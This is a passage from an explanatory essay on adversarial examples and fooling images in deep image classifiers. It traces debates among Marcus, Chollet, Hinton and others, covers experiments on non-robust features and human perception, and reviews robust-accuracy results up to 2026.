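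Marcus did suggest a common cause, which he had first studied in 1997. He trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers. They learned to copy the training numbers and some other even numbers, but failed on every odd number, answering 14 for 15, for example. The last binary digit of an even number is always 0, so the training data never required the networks to output a 1 there. Marcus concluded that neural networks can fill in between their training examples but cannot go beyond the region those examples cover, and he saw the vulnerability to fooling as an extension of this limit. This explanation fits fooling images well, because they are unlike anything in the training data. It fits adversarial examples less well, because they differ only slightly from images that the network labels correctly.

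Marcus's stronger evidence came from outside image classification. Jia and Liang added irrelevant sentences to passages in a reading test, and the average accuracy of sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%. Another group tested a system that had learned to play the video game Breakout, in which the player uses a paddle to knock a ball through a wall of bricks. The system failed when they moved the paddle to a different height or put an extra wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus took this to show that such systems do not have concepts like "wall" at all. He wanted to keep deep learning but argued that researchers would have to supplement it with other techniques to reach general AI.

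### Hinton's change of mind

Some of the people who built deep learning also came to see the errors as important. In 2015 LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote in the *Nature* review *Deep learning* that a network's higher layers "suppress irrelevant variations" such as pose and lighting, but stay sensitive to the small details that distinguish a white wolf from a Samoyed, a similar-looking white dog. This description does not mention adversarial examples, in which small details unrelated to the class determine the network's answer.

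In the science writer Mitchell Waldrop's *What are the limits of deep learning?* (2019), Hinton said he had at first considered adversarial examples "just an annoyance" but now thought they were "probably quite profound". "They tell us that we're doing something wrong," he said.

Hinton's remedy was the capsule network. A capsule is a group of units that together represent an object or part and its pose, such as its position and orientation. In *DARCCC* (2018), Frosst, Sabour and Hinton trained capsule networks both to classify an image and to redraw it from the capsule for the predicted class. If an attack makes the network classify a 3 as an 8, the redrawn digit will look like an 8 and differ from the input. Rejecting images that differed from their redrawn versions by more than a set threshold caught adversarial images very effectively on three datasets. An attacker who knew about the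 check could still defeat it, but usually only by making the image resemble the other class.

That last result is encouraging, because a person might then agree with the new label. But the check also worked quite well for ordinary convolutional networks trained to redraw their input, so much of the benefit may come from the redrawing rather than the capsules. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019), which Hinton co-wrote, still found that capsule networks were the best at detection. Goodfellow had called this kind of solution unsatisfying, since the system rejects the altered image without recognising what it shows. *Deep learning – deeper flaws?* (2018), a blog post, describes capsule networks that learned to read rotated digits and digits with inverted colours but could not read digits with both changes. In *Deep Learning for AI*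 (2021), their Turing Award lecture, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton still wrote only that networks that recognise objects from the geometry of their parts "should be" far less vulnerable.

By 2019, critics and pioneers of deep learning largely agreed that deep networks were brittle, but they disagreed about what to do. Douglas Heaven's *Why deep-learning AIs are so easy to fool* (2019), a feature in *Nature*, quotes Chollet as saying that there are "no fixes for the fundamental brittleness" of deep networks. Bengio, one of the field's pioneers, told Heaven that the networks lack a good model of how to pick out what matters. Marcus wanted to combine networks with hand-written rules, Chollet wanted systems that write their own programs, and Bengio wanted systems that learn by acting and experimenting in richer environments.

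### The argument step by step

Chollet and Marcus both had other reasons for their conclusions, but the part of the case that relies on adversarial examples has roughly this form:

1. Anyone who grasps a concept ignores changes that are irrelevant to it.
2. These networks do not ignore such changes.
3. So these networks lack the concepts that their labels name.
4. So deep learning, the method that produced them, cannot lead to general AI.

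Taken strictly, the first premise is false even of people. Someone who sees two equal lines as unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends still has the concept of length. It is more plausible that anyone who grasps a concept ignores most irrelevant changes and can correct the remaining mistakes by checking. The person can measure the lines, whereas AlexNet makes a single pass through its layers and cannot check its answer. This weaker premise still counts against the networks, but it makes grasping a concept a matter of degree.

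The evidence strongly supports the second premise for the worst case, a change that an attacker has searched for. On average, though, the networks ignore irrelevant changes, including heavy random noise and large differences in pose.

Fooling images require a different premise, because the network assigns a label even though nearly everything relevant to that label is missing from the image. This is partly because AlexNet must divide all its probability among 1,000 labels, with no option for "none of these". But it could have spread the probability thinly over many labels, and instead it put 99% on one.

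The third step goes further than the evidence. An altered panda image shows that something other than the features of pandas can decide the label, but not that those features have no influence. Many fooling images contained real features of the class, such as the red stitching of a baseball. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that the networks' grasp of their categories is partial and unreliable. Lipton's defence does not address this step, because he argued that nobody should have expected human-like cognition from deep learning, which Chollet could have accepted. If nearly all machine learning has the same weakness, the criticism applies to those other methods too.

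The fourth step requires the further premise that no change of training, data or architecture within deep learning would remove the weakness. Marcus could cite four years without a robust solution, and Goodfellow's list of failed remedies also supports the premise, but this was a short record for a young field. Chollet's argument from continuity was meant to apply to any deep network, but it does not establish the premise for image recognition, because the universal approximation theorem allows for a continuous network that resists these attacks, even if training has not produced one.

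Some evidence also counted against the premise. If Shalizi was right that the networks do exactly what they are trained to do, their failures are better evidence about the training goal than about what networks can learn. His notes cover a proposal by Chalupka and colleagues to change that goal by identifying which features of an image cause its label and restricting the learner to those. Adversarial training had also sharply reduced errors, though only against weak attacks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy regarded knowledge of the flaw as "an opportunity to fix it".

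Even if the weakness were permanent in image classifiers, the conclusion about general AI would depend on whether other abilities, such as reasoning and language, share it. Marcus's examples from reading tests and video games are more relevant to that question than altered photographs are, although they also came from systems trained for a single task.

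## Later tests of what the errors mean, 2018–2026

In 2019, researchers at MIT found that alterations like the one that made a network label a panda "gibbon" often carry real information about the wrong class, in patterns too faint for people to notice. This is relevant to whether the altered panda shows that a network lacks the concept of a panda. If the alteration were noise that happened to exploit one network's weights, the answer "gibbon" would have nothing to do with gibbons.

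### Training on wrongly labelled images

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) picked a wrong class for each training image in CIFAR-10, altered the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and saved it with the wrong label. To a person, every image in the new set looks mislabelled, such as a plain photograph of a dog labelled "frog". The researchers then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

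If the perturbations meant nothing, the new network should have scored about 10%, the rate for guessing among ten classes. It scored far higher, and the same happened with Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, wrong label picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
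| Perturbed images, wrong label set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gave the strongest evidence, although its scores were the lowest. If every dog in the training set is labeled "frog", a network that learns from the visible dogs will also call the dogs in the test "frogs", and get almost everything wrong. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have relied more on the perturbations than on the visible animals.

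Visible features may have helped the network trained on random labels. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that a perturbation towards "frog" can also very slightly strengthen the ordinary features of frogs, and that a network could learn from this leakage over many images. Goh trained a linear classifier on the random-label images using only ten features that small perturbations provably cannot overturn. It scored 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The matching CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, not the 88% Goh uses for comparison, which is the Restricted ImageNet score. The 23.5% is a lower bound, since more complex features could leak more. On the fixed-rule images the same test gave 6.81%, which is below chance, so Goh found no leakage there. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that the possibility of leakage was a main reason they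 had built the fixed-rule set.

### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues explain these results with a definition. A feature is any number $f(x)$ that one can compute from an image $x$. With two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst perturbation $\delta$ in the allowed set $\Delta$:

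$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Suppose a strong feature averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, and a faint feature averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If both follow normal distributions, the faint feature alone classifies about 98% of images correctly and the strong one 84%. But an attacker who can shift each feature by 0.2 can reverse the sign of the faint feature's average while barely changing the strong one. If the features are independent, the most accurate classifier weights each by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 for the strong feature and 40 for the faint one. A typical cat scores $1\times1 + 40\times0.1 = 5$. After the attack it scores $0.8 - 4 = -3.2$, so the classifier labels it a dog.

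This invented classifier is vulnerable because it makes the best possible use of the data, which standard training rewards. It has not overfitted. Tanay and Griffin had also traced the problem to directions in which images vary little, but they suspected that deep networks use those directions because of overfitting.

Fragile features also help explain transfer, since networks trained on similar data tend to find the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

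They then tried to remove the fragile features from the data by building images that keep mostly the features an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these filtered images produced networks with some resistance to attack, so the training data must be part of the cause. But the resistance is limited. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), letting an attacker change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. The network trained on the filtered images got 2.0% of images right, compared with 61.6% for one with adversarial training. They concluded that the filtered images still contain fragile features.

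Some adversarial examples don't use such features. In a reply to the MIT group, Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples that do not transfer, and new networks could not learn the classes from them. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that these "bugs" exist but claimed that fixing them would not be enough.

To measure how common the two kinds are, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. If a perturbation changes the copies' average output about as much as a real change of class would, it has probably altered features of the data. If the average output hardly changes, the perturbation exploits a quirk of one network. On CIFAR-10, many of the smallest successful perturbations exploited quirks, and most of the larger ones altered features. This fits the 2013 transfer test, in which perturbations fooled other networks more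 often when amplified. Adversarial training protected well against perturbations that exploit quirks. It also meant that altering features took a larger perturbation, though it did not stop larger attacks.

Gorton and Lewis instead attribute adversarial examples to superposition, where a network represents more features than it has units. The features therefore overlap and can interfere with each other. Unlike the MIT account, which concerns the features available in the data, this explanation concerns how networks store features.

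### Real properties or artefacts

The wrongly labelled images count against the idea that a fooled network's answers are arbitrary, but they don't show that the network understands its categories. A faint texture could occur in most photographs of frogs and have nothing to do with being a frog. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) mentions an extreme case in which researchers added to each CIFAR-10 image a single pixel that indicated its class. Networks learned to classify by that pixel and ignore the rest of the image.

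The philosopher Cameron Buckner suggests in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) that some of the invisible cues may be real properties that people cannot perceive, and that others may be artefacts like a lens flare. A flare can help predict where the sun is, but it comes from the camera rather than the scene. Both kinds of cue improve accuracy on test images, so accuracy cannot distinguish between them.

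Buckner connects this to a puzzle from Nelson Goodman. A thing is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald found so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as "emeralds are green", yet people expect future emeralds to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped people to notice properties that helped their ancestors survive. Buckner points out that this is only a practical reason to trust human categories, and that a network's stranger categories may predict as well or better, for instance in predicting how proteins fold, though people might then get predictions without an explanation they can understand.

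This is a fair challenge to the 2014 complaint that classifiers miss the "true underlying concepts", because that complaint assumes the true concepts are the ones people use. The challenge is stronger for proteins than for pandas, since people decide what the word "panda" covers. A panda classifier that changes its answer when no person would is wrong by the standard it was built to meet.

### Experiments on human viewers

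Goodfellow had argued in 2015 that if brains shared the networks' weakness, adversarial images would fool people too. He later helped test this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018). The team gave each of ten networks an extra layer that blurs images roughly as the eye does, then made perturbations that fool all ten at once. They showed the images to 38 people for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by flashing patterns, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Most of the perturbations changed pixels by 32 of the 255 brightness steps, which is enough for people to see and far more than in the panda image.

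In trials where neither answer was right, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", people chose the targeted class more often than chance. When the right answer was available, they made more mistakes than on clean images or on images with the same perturbation added upside down. Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 29 did worse than on clean images and 22 did worse than with the upside-down perturbation. Dujmović and colleagues noted that accuracy dropped by less than 10%.

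With unlimited time, people generally recognised the original object. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that feedback connections in the brain, which their networks lacked, may protect people from such attacks. They also raised the possibility that people have different weaknesses, which attacks designed on such networks do not exploit. The experiment therefore corrects Goodfellow's claim only for quick glances at heavily altered images.

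In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, tested whether perturbations affect people who have no time limit. They first repeated the cat-and-dog task under these conditions and found error rates of 13.5% with the perturbation and 8.9% with the same perturbation flipped. Some of the effect in the earlier study may therefore have come from perturbations that hid part of the animal.

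Their main experiments used much smaller changes. People saw two copies of one picture, such as an omelette, with one copy perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and said which looked more like a cat. With changes of only two brightness steps, about 390 people chose the copy perturbed towards the named class on 52% of trials, where guessing gives 50%. A network that was not used to make the images chose that copy on 85.3%. The human effect was statistically reliable and grew with the size of the perturbation, so Goodfellow was wrong if he meant that these perturbations have no effect on people. But the task was designed to reveal the effect, since both copies show the same object and only the perturbations can guide the choice. When people had to classify single images, they made few errors even at 16 steps.

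Fooling images need a different test because they have no correct label, so people's accuracy on them cannot drop. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone showed 200 people 48 of the evolved patterns from Nguyen and colleagues, each with AlexNet's label and a label from another of the images. People picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time. When people chose from all 48 labels, 88% of them matched the network more often than chance. The result was similar when the instructions asked what the image was without mentioning a machine.

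Dujmović and colleagues showed that the 88% figure is easy to misread. It is the share of people who agreed with the network, and matching the network's label on two of 48 images was enough to count as agreeing. By the same method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would count. The average person matched the network on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% by chance, and nobody matched it on as many as half.

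They also ran new experiments with alternatives that were harder to rule out. AlexNet labels one image, which contains a bright orange curve, "volcano" with more than 99% confidence. People had to choose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which could contain such a curve. Across ten such images, agreement with the network's labels fell to 28.5%, just above the 25% expected from guessing, while a group given randomly chosen alternatives agreed 49.8% of the time. On newly made images resembling television static, agreement was at chance.

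The experimenters chose the rival labels by eye to be difficult, so 28.5% is probably a low estimate, but the 10% average doesn't have this problem. The cue behind a network's label lets people narrow the options to things that share a colour or shape, whereas the network picks one class in a thousand with near certainty. These results bear little on Goodfellow's claim, because guessing a machine's label is different from being fooled by the image.

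### Robust accuracy by 2026

Critics who thought the weakness was permanent could point to the lack of a robust solution. Researchers now track progress by robust accuracy, the share of images a network still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one in the most damaging way within a set limit. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best result on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255 per pixel, rose from 44% to 71% in six years.

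Progress has since been slow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the 186 models on RobustBench, a public ranking that uses a standard set of four attacks. The best robust accuracy was 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet, where the limit is only 4/255. Both results date from 2024, as does the newest model on the list.

Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. The two leading models classify 93.6% and 78.8% of them correctly, while the best standard models reach 99.5% and 91.0%. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared robust models with standard ones of the same or a similar design, the robust models were on average about eight percentage points less accurate on both datasets. The MIT account predicts such a loss, since adversarial training makes a network stop using features that help it classify images. The loss may not be inevitable,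 as Ilyas and colleagues also describe data on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

Larger networks and more data help, but probably not enough. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of many sizes on up to 300 million artificial CIFAR-10 images. Their best model reached 74% accuracy on adversarial images, and the curves they fitted to predict the effect of further growth level off near 90%. Reaching human performance with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

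In a small study, people also scored about 90%. They disagreed with the original label on roughly a tenth of the attacked images, including one labeled "horse" that no longer looked like a horse. The realistic target is therefore about 90%, and the best models are about 15 points short of it, rather than 25 points short of 100%.

These images also show that people are not fully immune. Bartoldson and colleagues review earlier studies which found that people are easier to fool with perturbations made for adversarially trained networks, and extra time may not help. It is debatable whether such an image fools people or has become a picture of something else. Either way, the attacker had to change something people use to recognize images, which suggests that adversarial training moves networks closer to human features. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026),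 a study of adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, found that it doesn't move them all the way.

The quality of the training data may matter more than its amount. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 image classifiers on six kinds of attack, from colour changes to covering part of the object. For CLIP models, which learn from images paired with text, more data helped little without quality control. These attacks are milder than a worst-case search, so the results do not translate into robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues worried that if even CIFAR-10 has no strong defence, protecting large general-purpose models may be impractical.

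### Chollet's forecast about programming

Chollet's pessimism about deep learning went well beyond image classifiers. In 2017 he said that deep learning could not turn product descriptions into working code. Large language models, which are deep networks, now do this routinely.

The reasoning behind the forecast also failed. Even if most programs cannot be expressed as continuous transformations, a network can still write them. A language model can use continuous functions to compute probabilities for the next piece of text, and the code it writes then carries out the discrete steps. His view that more layers and more data would bring only superficial gains has also proved wrong for programming.

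Success at coding does not refute other parts of Chollet's argument. It is no evidence about whether understanding requires a life of moving and acting in the world. It is also weak evidence about "extreme generalization", because language models train on enormous amounts of existing code, and many requests resemble something in it. Chollet's example of the moon landing was about succeeding after only a few attempts, which writing code of this kind does not test.

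The forecast's failure also weakens the argument that fragile image classifiers reveal the limits of deep learning. Language models learned to program while the best listed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose only from 71% to 75%, so they did not need a solution to adversarial examples first.
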